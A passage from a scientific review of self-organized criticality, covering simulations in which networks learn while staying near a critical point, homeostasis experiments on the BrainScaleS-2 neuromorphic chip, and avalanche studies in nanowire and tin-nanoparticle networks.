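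STDP alone produces avalanches only if the external input is finely tuned. Short-term depression relaxes this requirement by weakening the excitatory synapses when the input is too strong. Strongly driven networks without depression oscillated, with average firing rates of about 300 Hz. Adding depression moved networks receiving external excitation at 240, 280 or 380 Hz closer to the avalanche regime. Avalanche sizes best fit a power law, with an exponent of about 1.5, at 230 Hz, very near the critical value. It is not clear how far the input can vary before the sizes stop following a power law.

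This model comes closest to what Sormunen and colleagues asked about, a network near the onset of both activity and synchrony. Although the network is close to oscillating, its avalanches have the exponents of a branching process. Ehsani and Jost explain this by showing that inhibition near the Bogdanov-Takens point rises and falls in proportion to excitation, so a single equation for excitatory activity can describe the network. That equation has the same form as the one for directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads or dies out. The match is not exact, because directed percolation has a silent state that activity cannot leave, whereas external input can always restart firing in this network.

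## Simulations that learn a task while staying critical

Most of the self-tuning networks described so far had no task. A brain has to store memories and skills in the same synapses that determine how close its activity is to a critical point. Learning tends to raise m by strengthening particular pathways, while a rule that holds m near 1 limits total connection strength. The two can therefore change the same synapse in opposite directions.

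Suppose a neuron has 100 targets and makes each of them fire with probability 0.01, so that m = 1. If learning raises ten of these probabilities to 0.05, m rises to 1.4. Dividing all 100 probabilities by 1.4 brings m back to 1. The ten strengthened connections are still five times as strong as the others, but their probability has fallen to about 0.036, which may be too low for a task that needs a reliable response.

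This conflict need not be severe. Sormunen and colleagues' network stayed critical while its connections drifted, so a network could in principle learn by moving along the critical surface. Whether it does depends on the rules that change its synapses.

### Storing memories

An associative memory network completes a stored pattern when it receives a damaged version. In *Critical dynamics in associative memory networks*, Uhlig, Levina and colleagues (2013) tried to make such a network critical. Each pattern was a random set of 30 active neurons out of 300. They stored the patterns by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. To test recall, they swapped one active neuron in a pattern for an inactive one and checked whether the network's next state was closer to the original.

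Without any mechanism for reaching criticality, recall was almost perfect up to about 21 patterns and failed at about 39. Although the researchers always set the average synaptic strength to the critical value, avalanche sizes followed a power law only with about 180 patterns or more, far too many to recall. With few patterns, most pairs of neurons have no pattern in common and therefore no connection. If the patterns are random, about a fifth of the pairs would be connected at 21 patterns and about four fifths at 180.

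Uhlig and colleagues then alternated between two kinds of plasticity. A homeostatic rule weakened the synapses if the first spike of an avalanche activated more than about one other neuron, and strengthened them if it activated fewer. Once avalanche sizes were close to a power law, the researchers tested whether the network could still recall its patterns. If it couldn't, Hebbian learning moved the synapses towards their ideal strengths for memory, 1% of the remaining distance at a time, until recall improved. The cycle then started again.

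The network eventually passed both tests in succession, but the number of Hebbian steps required rose about a hundredfold as the number of patterns increased. In the range where most simulations succeeded, the network reconstructed more than 90% of the patterns with an average error of less than one neuron. But recall began to fail with fewer patterns than in the pure memory network, and it failed more abruptly.

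When synaptic depression replaced the homeostatic rule, the limit was again about 39 patterns, the same as without criticality. Hebbian learning now set each synapse's fully rested strength, while depression changed only its current strength, so avalanches could not erase the memories. The lower capacity in the first version therefore seems to come from two rules overwriting the same variable.

Even so, Uhlig and colleagues found that the pure memory network recalled patterns more accurately. They suggest this is because its connections are equally strong in both directions between any two neurons, and the adjustments towards criticality destroy this symmetry. More fundamentally, they note that a critical network rarely returns to an earlier state, whereas this kind of recall requires activity to settle into one of a few stored states.

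The recall test calculates a single noise-free step, without avalanches, using a firing threshold chosen separately for the test. During spontaneous activity, the avalanches never came close to a stored pattern. The simulations show that one set of synapses can support both critical activity and memory, but not that critical activity helps with recall. Zeraati and colleagues suggest that criticality might suit memories that unfold over time better than fixed patterns. They describe models by Scarpetta and colleagues that stored sequences through STDP while producing power-law avalanches, but in those models the modellers controlled the neurons' excitability.

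### Learning sequences

*Criticality meets learning* (Del Papa, Priesemann and Triesch, 2017) starts from a network that earlier researchers had designed to learn sequences, without considering criticality. It has 200 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, which either fire or stay silent at each time step. STDP changes the excitatory synapses, and a related rule changes the inhibitory ones. Other rules fix the total strength of each neuron's inputs, add random new connections, and adjust firing thresholds so that each excitatory neuron fires in a tenth of the time steps.

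With a moderate amount of noise and no other input, the network produced power-law avalanches after about two million steps. Del Papa and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Avalanche statistics |
|---|---|
| No plasticity from the start | No power law |
| All plasticity stopped in the mature network | Power law remains, with more very large avalanches |
| Noise variance ten times lower | No power law, and activity sometimes dies out |
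| Noise variance 100 times higher | No power law, and neurons fire independently |
| Random input begins | Large avalanches briefly more common, then recovery |
| Repeating sequences as input | No power law |

So the network needs plasticity to reach this state but not to stay in it, and its avalanche statistics pass the switch-off test. The brief disturbance when random input begins resembles what Clawson and colleagues saw in turtles.

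It is less clear that the state is critical. The size exponent of 1.28 and duration exponent of 1.45 predict a growth exponent of about 1.6, but the measured value was 1.3, a DCC of about 0.3. Del Papa and colleagues claim only that the network shows signatures of criticality, which seems the right description.

In one learning task, the network received two sequences in random order. One was an A, several Bs and a C, and the other was a D, several Es and an F. Each letter made a particular group of neurons fire, and a separate layer of neurons had to predict the next letter. The network had to keep count of the Bs to predict when they would end. Its predictions were right more than 90% of the time without noise, but noise lowered its accuracy, especially for long sequences.

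The noise that makes power laws possible therefore harms this kind of learning, probably because the network stores the count only in its current pattern of activity, which noise disturbs. A network that needed less noise to reach a critical point might not have this problem.

Power laws disappeared during the task at every sequence length, though the distributions were smoother for longer sequences. Power laws were also absent in a second task, in which the network learned to predict random sequences of up to 100 letters with at least about 88% accuracy. A short repeating input presumably makes the network repeat similar bursts, which favours avalanches of particular sizes. Structured input doesn't always have this effect. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* reports the opposite in cultured neurons.

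### Gradient descent against homeostasis

Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce errors. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Simon Vock and Christian Meisel combined gradient descent with the local homeostatic rule that had brought their nine-layer networks to a branching parameter of 1. Each neuron in these networks outputs a continuous number instead of spiking, and signals pass through the layers once, without loops, so the networks have no avalanches in the sense used for spiking networks.

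A neuron's activity here means how much its output varies from one image to another. If the output varies less than the input pixels do on average, the rule makes some of the neuron's incoming weights larger by a fixed step c, whether they are positive or negative. If it varies more, the rule makes them smaller by the same amount.

Vock and Meisel measured the branching parameter as the activity of the output layer divided by that of the input, so it describes the whole network. If each of the ten sets of connections reduced activity by 10%, this ratio would be about 0.35. They also measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which a small change in the input grows or shrinks from layer to layer. It is

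λ = (ln Λ)/L,

where L is the number of layers and Λ is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change in the image. At λ = 0.1, the change grows by about 11% per layer and becomes roughly 2.5 times as large over nine layers. A negative λ means that it fades, and the critical value is 0.

The homeostatic rule alone brought λ close to 0, whether the weights started at a quarter or twice their standard size. This is a useful check because the rule does not use λ, whereas its activity target nearly requires a branching parameter of 1.

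The researchers then trained a network with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent alone pushed λ steadily further above 0, into the supercritical range. Adding a homeostatic update after each gradient step counteracted this, and large enough values of c kept the network near the critical point throughout training. But accuracy was highest without homeostasis and fell steadily as c increased from 0.00001 to 0.001.

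To find out why, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 if both change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was low and negative, and it became more negative with larger homeostatic steps. They concluded that the two rules move the weights in substantially different directions.

The negative sign and the trend are evidence that the homeostatic and gradient updates partly oppose each other, but the low value alone means little. Each homeostatic update changes 1% of the incoming weights of half the neurons, or 0.5% of all weights. If the gradient update were spread evenly over all weights, the similarity could not exceed √0.005, or about 0.07, even if the two updates agreed on every weight they both changed.

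The size of the homeostatic changes may be just as important. One pass through the 60,000 training images takes 1,875 updates of 32 images each, so homeostasis changes each weight about nine times per pass. At c = 0.001, these changes could total 0.009, while the initial weights were no larger than 0.005. The rule also changes strong and weak weights by the same amount. Synaptic scaling would preserve their relative strengths, so it might do less damage to what the network has learned.

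### Making criticality part of learning

Other evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from this rule and not from criticality. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) had earlier used gradient descent to minimize the classification error plus a penalty proportional to (λ − λ_t)², where λ_t is a target they chose. Training therefore favored weights that both classified digits correctly and kept λ near the target. With a target of 0, accuracy on MNIST improved for all four methods of choosing the initial weights.

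The penalty also helped a network learn 2,000 tasks in sequence, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of image. With ordinary training, the network gradually became worse at learning new tasks and moved far into the supercritical range. Keeping λ near 0 prevented most of this decline. In both experiments the penalty worked best at moderate strength, and accuracy in the sequence of tasks dropped slightly when it was too strong.

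Staying critical thus reduced accuracy under one method and increased it under another, on the same set of digits. The penalty shows that learning and criticality are compatible, but someone has to choose its target, and λ has to be calculated for the whole network, so this is not self-organized criticality. The 2026 work proposes adding a signal about task performance to the local rule, which might let a network learn the task while tuning itself.

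*Learning as a phenomenon occurring in a critical state* (de Arcangelis and Herrmann, 2010) is an older example of learning from errors with only a simple feedback signal. The networks had 1,000 threshold neurons, and their avalanches followed power laws. One task was XOR, in which an output neuron should fire if exactly one of two input neurons is active. After a wrong answer, the learning rule adjusted only the synapses that had carried the signal, with the largest changes closest to the output. About 80% of the networks eventually learned XOR.

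Making the changes ten times smaller increased the success rate by about 12% of its value, but learning took ten times as long. De Arcangelis and Herrmann did not compare their networks with subcritical or supercritical ones, so they didn't show that criticality helped. *Optimal percentage of inhibitory synapses in multi-task learning* reports that purely excitatory networks with avalanches of all sizes at rest gave correct answers only when every neuron took part. These networks therefore looked critical at rest but not while performing the task.

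Learning sometimes produces signs of criticality without a separate homeostatic rule. *Structural plasticity driven by task performance leads to criticality signatures* describes networks of oscillators that developed such signs when rewiring was guided only by how well they classified their inputs. In *A biologically plausible learning rule for the Infomax on recurrent neural networks*, a rule designed to maximize information produced avalanches whose size distribution had an exponent of about 3/2. Neither result establishes that the networks were at a critical point, but both count against the idea that learning always opposes critical dynamics.

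Learning can push networks to either side of the critical point. Gradient descent made Vock and Meisel's digit classifiers supercritical, while Zeraati and colleagues cite several learning networks that became subcritical. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the smallest network had power-law avalanches at its best stage of training, but larger ones stayed subcritical throughout. A homeostatic rule therefore has to be able to correct deviations in both directions.

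### Reliable responses from changing synapses

Plasticity can disturb a network's responses even when the network is learning nothing new. In many brain areas, the set of neurons that responds to a given stimulus changes gradually over days or weeks, although the animal perceives and behaves much as before. Yang and colleagues argue that self-organized criticality limits this change, which is called representational drift.

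They analysed recordings from the visual cortex of 78 mice that watched the same 30-second film in three sessions on different days. In one mouse, nearly half of the neurons active during a given second of film changed between sessions. But seconds that produced similar responses in one session tended to do so in the others, and these similarities held about as well over long intervals as over short ones. The mice's spontaneous activity had a DCC of 0.05.

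Their spiking network with self-adjusting inhibition behaved much the same way. When random changes replaced its plasticity, the drift kept accumulating. This comparison is weak evidence about criticality, because random changes should accumulate in any network, whereas homeostasis pulls each neuron back towards its target rate.

Comparing networks with different inhibitory decay times is a better test, because homeostasis was active in all of them. The decoder did best at the near-critical value of 6 milliseconds, and this held for other stimulus durations and other ways of training the decoder. In this model, being near the critical point seems to make responses more reliable.

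However, the network has no task, and its synapses change only to regulate firing rates. The result shows that homeostatic plasticity can preserve useful responses near a critical point, but not whether it would preserve something the network had learned.

### Conflicts that a better rule would not remove

The competition over synaptic strength seems to come from particular rules. Uhlig and colleagues greatly reduced it by having learning and depression act on different variables. Vock and Meisel did the same by minimizing errors and distance from criticality together. No experiment described here shows that a fixed m leaves too little freedom to learn.

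More generally, some tasks don't benefit from criticality, which makes a network's responses variable and preserves traces of past input for a long time. Zeraati and colleagues argue that subcritical activity may be preferable when a task needs reliable responses, and they note that on an analog chip only complex tasks benefited from criticality. Storing fixed patterns also seems to work better away from the critical point. Yang and colleagues found both sensitivity and reliability in balanced networks, which suggests that whether criticality suits a task also depends on the kind of critical point.

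In the kind of network Zierenberg and colleagues studied, steady input keeps m below 1 whatever the learning rule. Such a network usually needs input to work on a task, so it can be close to the critical point but not at it.

Artificial networks may also operate in the quasi-critical state that Goetz and colleagues propose for the cortex. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) treats biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, as the equivalent of an external drive. The biases remove the true critical point and leave a line along which the network's sensitivity is as high as possible but finite. The networks that learned well were near this quasi-critical line.

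## Experiments on an analog neuromorphic chip

Neuromorphic hardware uses electronic circuits that physically behave like neurons and synapses. Unlike simulated neurons, which follow their equations exactly, these circuits differ slightly from one another because of how they are manufactured. Self-tuning could spare engineers from finding suitable settings for every circuit. In *Criticality as a Set-Point for Adaptive Behavior in Neuromorphic Hardware*, Srinivasa, Stepp and Cruz-Albrecht (2015) proposed that such hardware should regulate itself towards criticality. In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2020) used a chip to test Zierenberg and colleagues' theory that homeostasis and input together determine how close a network is to its critical point.

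### The chip and its plasticity rule

The experiments ran on a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University. The prototype has 32 neurons and a 32 × 32 grid of synapses. Each neuron has 32 incoming synapses, of which 6 (about 20%) are inhibitory, and a physical voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. A processor on the same chip updates the synaptic weights while the analog circuits run.

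The circuits run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a homeostatic process that takes a day in the brain would take less than a minute and a half on the chip. Cramer and colleagues give most durations in network time, which is how long the same process would take in biological neurons.

About once per second of network time, the processor changes each weight w by

Δw = −λ₁f − λ₂w + n.

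The term f measures how often and how closely the sending neuron fired just after the receiving one. As in ordinary STDP, firing in this order weakens the synapse. The second term is a slow decay, and n is a random number that is positive on average. With the chosen settings, the last two terms together make the weights drift upward.

This rule has no target rate, but it still stabilizes firing. When neurons fire more often, more pairs of spikes occur by chance in the order that weakens synapses, while the upward drift doesn't depend on firing. The two effects balance at about 20 spikes per second per neuron. When Cramer and colleagues added the half of STDP that strengthens synapses, the network became unstable.

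The neurons were not calibrated individually and differed a lot. For instance, the time constant of a neuron's voltage leak averaged 1.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 milliseconds. Firing still stabilized, which is good evidence that the homeostatic rule works without precisely matched neurons.

### Input as the control knob

Each neuron has 32 incoming synapses. The experimenters set how many of these, K_ext, carry random spikes from outside the network, and the rest carry spikes from within it. At K_ext = 32, the neurons have no connections with one another, and at K_ext = 0, the network would receive no outside input. The experiments covered values from 6 to 32.

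For each value, Cramer and colleagues started 100 networks with all weights at zero and let plasticity run for 625 seconds of network time. They then froze the weights and recorded the activity for another 104 seconds, so any signs of criticality they found did not depend on ongoing plasticity.

Neurons with 18 input synapses each fired irregularly and asynchronously, but when each had only 8, irregular bursts spread through the network. This agrees with Zierenberg and colleagues' formula, m = 1 − h/r*.

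At low K_ext, avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent close to 1.5. The estimated m approached 1 but stayed below it at every setting. A power law usually fitted better than an exponential even at high K_ext, so this comparison is not very informative. The exponent and the cut-off are more useful, because only low K_ext gave both an exponent near 1.5 and the largest avalanches. The cut-off fell again at the lowest K_ext settings, which Cramer and colleagues attribute to the instability of such a small network.

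Lowering K_ext also adds connections within the network, so it changes more than the input. As a check, the researchers kept K_ext fixed and varied the rate of the input spikes. Lowering the rate had the same effects as lowering K_ext, and the lowest rates even took the network past the critical point.

The chip is small for a study of avalanches. In an avalanche of 100 spikes, each of its 32 neurons fires about three times on average, whereas the branches of an ideal branching process never meet. Experiments on a chip of one size also can't test whether the cut-off grows with the network, as it should at a critical point. Cramer and colleagues tested this in software, using idealized neurons without noise or manufacturing differences. The cut-off grew roughly as N^1.6, where N is the number of neurons, so it about tripled when the network doubled in size. This is fairly strong evidence that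 the idealized network approaches a critical point, but the evidence for the chip is less direct.

They also added a pulse of six input spikes and measured how much the network's activity changed. The response was largest at low K_ext, as expected near a critical point. However, they divided the response by the square of K_ext to correct for the weaker connection to the input, and this division alone makes the result about five times larger at 8 input synapses than at 18.

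### A match that shows less than it seems to

The autocorrelation time was longest at low K_ext. Cramer and colleagues measured it directly and calculated it from m with the formula for a branching process, τ = −Δt/ln m. The measured and calculated values had a correlation of 0.998 across all the networks. They took this as support for the hypothesis that the network is close to a critical branching process.

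The near-perfect match follows mostly from how m was estimated. The estimate is the slope of the best-fitting line when the activity in each time bin is plotted against the activity in the bin before. This slope is the autocorrelation at a delay of one bin. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially, the slope is e^(−Δt/τ), and putting it into the formula gives back τ, whatever mechanism produced the activity. The match therefore shows that the autocorrelation decays roughly exponentially, as it does in a branching process but also in many other processes.

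### Which tasks benefit

Cramer and colleagues next tested whether being near the critical point helps the network perform a task. They used reservoir computing, in which the recurrent network's weights stay fixed and only a simple readout is trained. All the input synapses received the same random train of spikes. The researchers divided time into 1-millisecond steps and counted a step as 1 if it contained an input spike and 0 if it didn't. The readout had to use the activity of 16 randomly chosen neurons to determine how many of the last n steps were 1 (the sum task) or whether that number was odd or even (the parity task).

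Networks did best at summing the last 5 steps when they were away from criticality. They summed the last 25 better when they were closer to the critical point, and being closer helped even more with parity. When the readout could use only 8 or 4 neurons, the advantage of criticality increased for parity but not for sums. A third task, whose output depends nonlinearly on past inputs and outputs, also favoured networks closer to criticality as it became more complex.

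The reason seems to be how long the network remembers its input. A single neuron's activity contained information about the input for about 60 milliseconds at low K_ext and 20 milliseconds at high K_ext. But at short delays it contained less information at low K_ext, and the total over all delays stayed roughly constant. So, at least in single neurons, a network near criticality spreads roughly the same amount of memory over a longer time. This helps with tasks that depend on older input, but when a task depends only on the latest input, the remaining information about older input interferes.

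This finding contradicts the common view that criticality is best for computation in general. It is less clear whether distance from criticality explains the result, because raising K_ext or the input rate also strengthens the input. A network with more input synapses might do better on recent input for that reason alone. Separating the two explanations would require changing m while keeping input strength fixed.

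The shortest tasks, computing the sum and the parity of the last five steps, are also nearly identical. At the stated rate of 29 input spikes per second, only about 3% of steps contain a spike, and fewer than 1% of five-step windows contain more than one, so the sum and the parity are almost always the same number, 0 or 1. It's puzzling that the two tasks had different best settings. One possible reason is that the readout's training gave extra weight to rare answers.

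### Switching between settings

If different tasks need different settings, changing settings quickly would be useful. Cramer and colleagues took networks that had settled with 30% of their synapses carrying input and raised the share to 80%. The networks reached their new state after about 50 updates, or 50 seconds of network time. The opposite change took about 500 updates, which is only half a second of real time. In both directions, m and task performance ended up the same as in networks that had started with zero weights. The final state therefore seems to depend on the input and not on the network's history.

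The change towards criticality is probably slower because it relies on the gradual upward drift of the connection strengths. In the other direction, strong input arrives while the connections are still strong, and the resulting spikes can weaken them quickly.

The network did best on parity over 15 steps with low input (30%) and on parity over 5 steps with high input (80%). The 5-step result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the network did better on that task when it was closer to the critical point. The two results could both be true if the best input level lies between 30% and 80%, since this experiment compared only those two levels. Either way, parity over 5 steps is not a clear example of a task that needs criticality.

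The experimenters chose the share of input for each task, which some might count as tuning from outside, but the network then adjusted its own synapses.

The chip also made the experiments faster. It took 6 seconds to run 600 seconds of network time with plasticity, while a simulation on one processor core took 570 seconds. The advantage should grow with network size, because the chip's circuits all work in parallel, while the simulation updates each synapse in turn.

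### A larger chip that switches between two states

The full-size BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons. Cramer, Kreft and colleagues (2023), in *Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware*, used it to study why weak input makes fluctuations in activity last longer. Each neuron received about 100 connections from within the network, and its voltage leaked away over about 20 milliseconds. As before, 20% of the neurons were inhibitory.

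This time the homeostatic rule had an explicit target. The processor counted each neuron's spikes for 5 seconds, then selected a random 2.3% of the synapses within the network and changed them by

Δw = λ(r* − r),

where r is the receiving neuron's firing rate, r* is the target of 10 Hz and λ is about 0.47. Weights are whole numbers from 0 to 63. If a neuron fires at 8 Hz, each selected synapse gains about one unit. The rule treats inhibitory synapses in the same way, so it also strengthens inhibition onto neurons that are too quiet. It presumably still works because excitatory synapses are four times as numerous. After 1,000 updates, the researchers fixed all the weights and recorded for 100 seconds of network time.

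As the theory predicts, networks with less input developed stronger connections and longer autocorrelation times. Each neuron received hundreds of weak input spikes per second. Above about 800 per second, activity faded quickly. Below that, the autocorrelation time rose steeply as input fell, exceeding 500 milliseconds at the lowest input rates.

But Cramer and colleagues found no power law in the avalanche sizes. At low input, the network kept switching between an active state and a nearly silent one. They fitted the activity with a model that has two states and a fixed chance of switching in each time bin. If the chance is p in the active state and q in the quiet one, the autocorrelation time is

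τ = −Δt/ln(1 − p − q).

With bins of 5 milliseconds and p = q = 0.005, each state lasts one second on average and τ is about 500 milliseconds. At low inputs, the fitted model gave nearly the same autocorrelation times as the recordings. It also explained where avalanche sizes were cut off, since a large avalanche was a long stay in the active state.

The switching continued with homeostasis turned off, so it differs from the sawtooth pattern of the depression models and from the bursts in Zierenberg and colleagues' simulations, which both depend on continuing changes in the synapses. A network can therefore pass the switch-off test without being critical.

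Software simulations with the chip's parameters showed the same switching. It also appeared on the chip with a second version of the homeostatic rule, which made smaller changes to all the synapses. The switching is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the hardware or of the first version of the rule.

### Why weak input leads to switching

Cramer and colleagues explain the switching with a simple theory of the fraction of active neurons, ρ:

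dρ/dt = h − aρ − bρ² + noise.

Here h is the input, and bρ² keeps activity from growing without limit. If the connections are strong, a is negative and low activity tends to grow. The noise is proportional to √(ρ/N), because the number of active neurons fluctuates more, relative to its average, in a small network. A chance fluctuation can therefore silence a small network, and if the input is weak, activity takes some time to restart.

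In this theory, the network has two states if a is negative enough and h is below σ²/(2N), where σ is the noise strength. The limit on h falls as the network grows, so a large enough network should lose its quiet state. The simulations did not reach that point. As the network grew from 256 to 1,024 neurons, the two states became more distinct. The autocorrelation time grew exponentially with network size at 700 input spikes per second, grew as a power law at 800, and levelled off at higher rates.

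Exponential growth is typical of a system that has to cross a barrier between two states. Power-law growth is more typical of a critical point, so the network might still be critical at the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour. Cramer and colleagues describe the bistable network as near a phase transition and compare it with self-organized bistability, in which feedback brings a system to the edge of a sudden transition instead of a continuous one.

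### What this changes about the first study

The follow-up considerably weakens one part of the evidence from 2020, because neither an m slightly below 1 nor the correlation of 0.998 can distinguish a nearly critical network from one that switches between two states. If the network that stays in each state for one second on average has steady activity within each state, the activity in one bin predicts the activity in the next with a slope of 0.99. The method used in 2020 would then give m = 0.99, and the branching formula would give the correct autocorrelation time.

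The smaller network was not necessarily bistable. It had a different plasticity rule from the larger network and about a sixteenth as many neurons, which were much faster. It also produced power laws with an exponent near 1.5, which the larger network did not, and in software the cut-off grew with network size. These results are now the main evidence that the smaller network was near a critical point. A direct check for bistability would be to plot how often each level of total activity occurred. Two peaks would suggest switching between two states, while a single broad peak would fit a nearly critical network better.

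The finding about tasks depends less on the mechanism, because the readout can use a long memory whatever produces it. The 2020 experiments show convincingly that the best input strength depends on how much memory a task requires. The claim that each task has a best distance from criticality is plausible for that network, but it also requires that the network was nearly critical.

The larger chip was even more efficient than the prototype. It ran 6,000 seconds of network time in about 6 seconds and drew about a tenth of a watt. The equivalent simulation took about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, and drew about 50 watts.

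### Homeostasis on other hardware

Later work on BrainScaleS-2 has made it easier to try other plasticity rules and larger networks. *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, 2024) introduced software for describing a network and its plasticity rule together. In *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024), a single synapse on the chip accurately followed a more complicated calcium-based rule that models how memories become lasting. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) and *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) cover connecting several chips. Experiments on networks spread over many chips could test whether the quiet state eventually disappears, as the theory predicts.

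Other platforms have homeostasis built into their neurons. The chip described in *DYNAP-SE2* (2023) has circuits for both synaptic scaling and short-term depression, so experimenters could in principle compare the two mechanisms on the same hardware. *A Brain-Inspired Homeostatic Neuron Based on Phase-Change Memories for Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Muñoz-Martin, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron built from phase-change memory, a material whose electrical resistance depends on its internal structure. Homeostasis made the system more robust when it learned several patterns through STDP.

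Homeostasis can also lead a chip to a quite different state, the inhibition-stabilized regime, in which excitation alone would grow out of control but inhibition responds strongly enough to keep it steady. Maryada, Soldado Magraner and colleagues (2025) used homeostasis to bring analog networks into this regime in *Stable recurrent dynamics in heterogeneous neuromorphic computing systems*. Ordinary homeostatic rules have trouble here because of the paradoxical effect, in which extra excitation to the inhibitory neurons first quiets the excitatory neurons that drive them, so the inhibitory neurons end up firing less. A rule that strengthens excitation onto inhibitory neurons when they are too quiet can therefore make them even quieter.

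Maryada and colleagues avoided this problem with a rule in which synaptic changes depend on the target rates of both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Their networks sustained their own activity and could hold several stable memories, despite large differences between circuits and between chips. Like the bistable network on BrainScaleS-2, they tuned themselves to a state that is not defined by critical avalanches.

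## Experiments on nanowire and nanoparticle networks

Unlike the BrainScaleS-2 chip, where a processor applies plasticity rules that researchers wrote, networks of metal nanowires or nanoparticles have no processor to change their connections. The wires or particles settle at random on a surface, and applying a voltage moves atoms, which changes the connections. Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*, call these networks self-organising because electrical stimulation can give them new structures and properties. Self-organized criticality requires more, because the changes must also lead to a critical point.

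### How the networks form

Researchers make a nanowire network by letting a drop of liquid containing silver wires dry on a flat surface. In *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used wires about 7 micrometres long, with roughly 25,000 in a square half a millimetre wide. A polymer coating about a nanometre thick separates the metal of crossing wires, so a fresh network barely conducts electricity.

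In *Atomic scale dynamics drive brain-like avalanches in percolating nanostructured networks* (2020), Pike, Bose and colleagues deposited uncoated tin nanoparticles between two gold electrodes 100 micrometres apart. The particles merged into grains about 20 nanometres wide, and touching grains formed conducting groups with small gaps between them. Electrons can cross a gap by quantum tunnelling, but the current drops steeply as the gap widens. In the paper's simulations, widening a gap by 1% of a particle's diameter cuts its conductance by almost two thirds.

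As more particles land, the groups join up until a connected path runs from one side of the film to the other. This first happens at the percolation threshold, which is about 68% coverage for these films. The threshold is a critical point in the film's geometry, and near it there are groups of all sizes. *Long-range temporal correlations in scale-free neuromorphic networks* reports that such films also have short paths and many local clusters, like networks of neurons. But the films are near the threshold because the researchers stopped adding particles when the films began to conduct.

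### How a junction switches

The crossing of two wires, or the gap between two groups of particles, is a memristive junction, meaning that its conductance depends on past current or voltage. In a nanowire network, an applied voltage drives silver ions from one wire through the coating. At the other wire, the ions turn back into metal and gradually build a filament across the junction. A complete filament has a conductance of about one conductance quantum (G₀), which is equivalent to a resistance of 12.9 kilohms. When the voltage is removed, the filament tends to dissolve within milliseconds to seconds.

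In the tin films, a strong electric field makes surface atoms pile up into a small mound, which can grow into a filament that bridges the gap. A large current can later break this filament by pushing its atoms away. Pike and colleagues recorded one gap during three voltage pulses. The mound almost closed the gap during the second pulse, shrank back, and completed the bridge during the third. They compare this to a neuron that adds up its inputs, loses some of the total between them, and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

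### From one switch to an avalanche

When one junction switches, it affects others because the voltages along any path between the electrodes must add up to the applied voltage. If the voltage across one junction falls, the voltage across others on the same path must rise.

Hochstetter and colleagues simulated this process in a network of 100 wires and 261 junctions. A filament grows only while the voltage across its junction exceeds 0.01 volts, and grows faster as the excess increases. The shortest path between the electrodes had nine junctions, and the applied voltage was 0.099 volts. Junctions near the electrodes received the largest shares of this voltage, so their filaments grew first. After about 0.8 seconds, the first junction began to conduct well and its voltage fell back to 0.01 volts. This raised the voltage across neighbouring junctions, pushing some of them over the threshold.

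After about 6 seconds, the last junction on the path began to conduct. All nine then shared the voltage equally, at 0.011 volts each, which was above the 0.01-volt threshold. Their filaments therefore grew together, and the conductance of the whole network rose sharply. With only 0.08 volts applied, the path would never have been completed, because keeping nine junctions at the threshold takes 0.09 volts.

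Once a path exists, it survives until the applied voltage falls below half of this 0.09-volt threshold. Between 0.045 and 0.09 volts, the network can therefore be in either a low- or a high-conductance state, depending on its history. This makes the transition discontinuous, whereas self-organized criticality usually requires a continuous one.

### Avalanches in tin films

In 2019, Joshua Mallinson and five colleagues published the first evidence of critical avalanches in such networks, in *Avalanches and criticality in self-organized nanoscale networks*. They used tin films and methods that neuroscientists had developed (Mallinson, Shirai and colleagues, 2020, *Avalanches, criticality and correlations in self-organised nanoscale networks*). According to Pike and colleagues, from the same group, the researchers applied a constant voltage, measured the film's conductance ten times a second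 for many hours, and counted each abrupt change as an event. They defined avalanches as in neuronal recordings, but used these events instead of spikes and made each time bin as long as the average interval between events.

For a representative recording, the size exponent a was 1.6 and the duration exponent b was 2.0. These predict a growth exponent g of about 1.7, while a direct fit gave 1.49. A third estimate, 1.39, came from rescaling avalanches of different durations until their average shapes matched. Pike and colleagues consider the three values consistent and call such agreement a rigorous requirement for criticality. The requirement wasn't very demanding here, because a and b each had an uncertainty of 0.1, so the predicted g could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.2.

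The researchers also shuffled the intervals between events, which kept their lengths but randomized their order. In the original recording, the correlation between events dropped by only about 28% when the delay became ten times as long. Shuffling weakened this correlation, so the order of the intervals matters. That is expected if events trigger one another, though a slow change in the film's condition could also produce correlations. Caravelli and colleagues show that the pattern looks much the same when the sampling is 1,000 times faster, so the slow measurements did not create it.

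Two simulations of the same kind of film help to explain the avalanches. In one, any gap with a strong enough field, or filament with a large enough current, had a 0.1% chance of switching at each step. Switching still redistributed the voltage, but avalanche sizes and durations fell off exponentially. In the other, junctions changed gradually:

When the field E across a gap exceeds the threshold E_T, Δd = r_d(E − E_T), and when the current I through a filament exceeds the threshold I_T, Δw = r_w(I − I_T).

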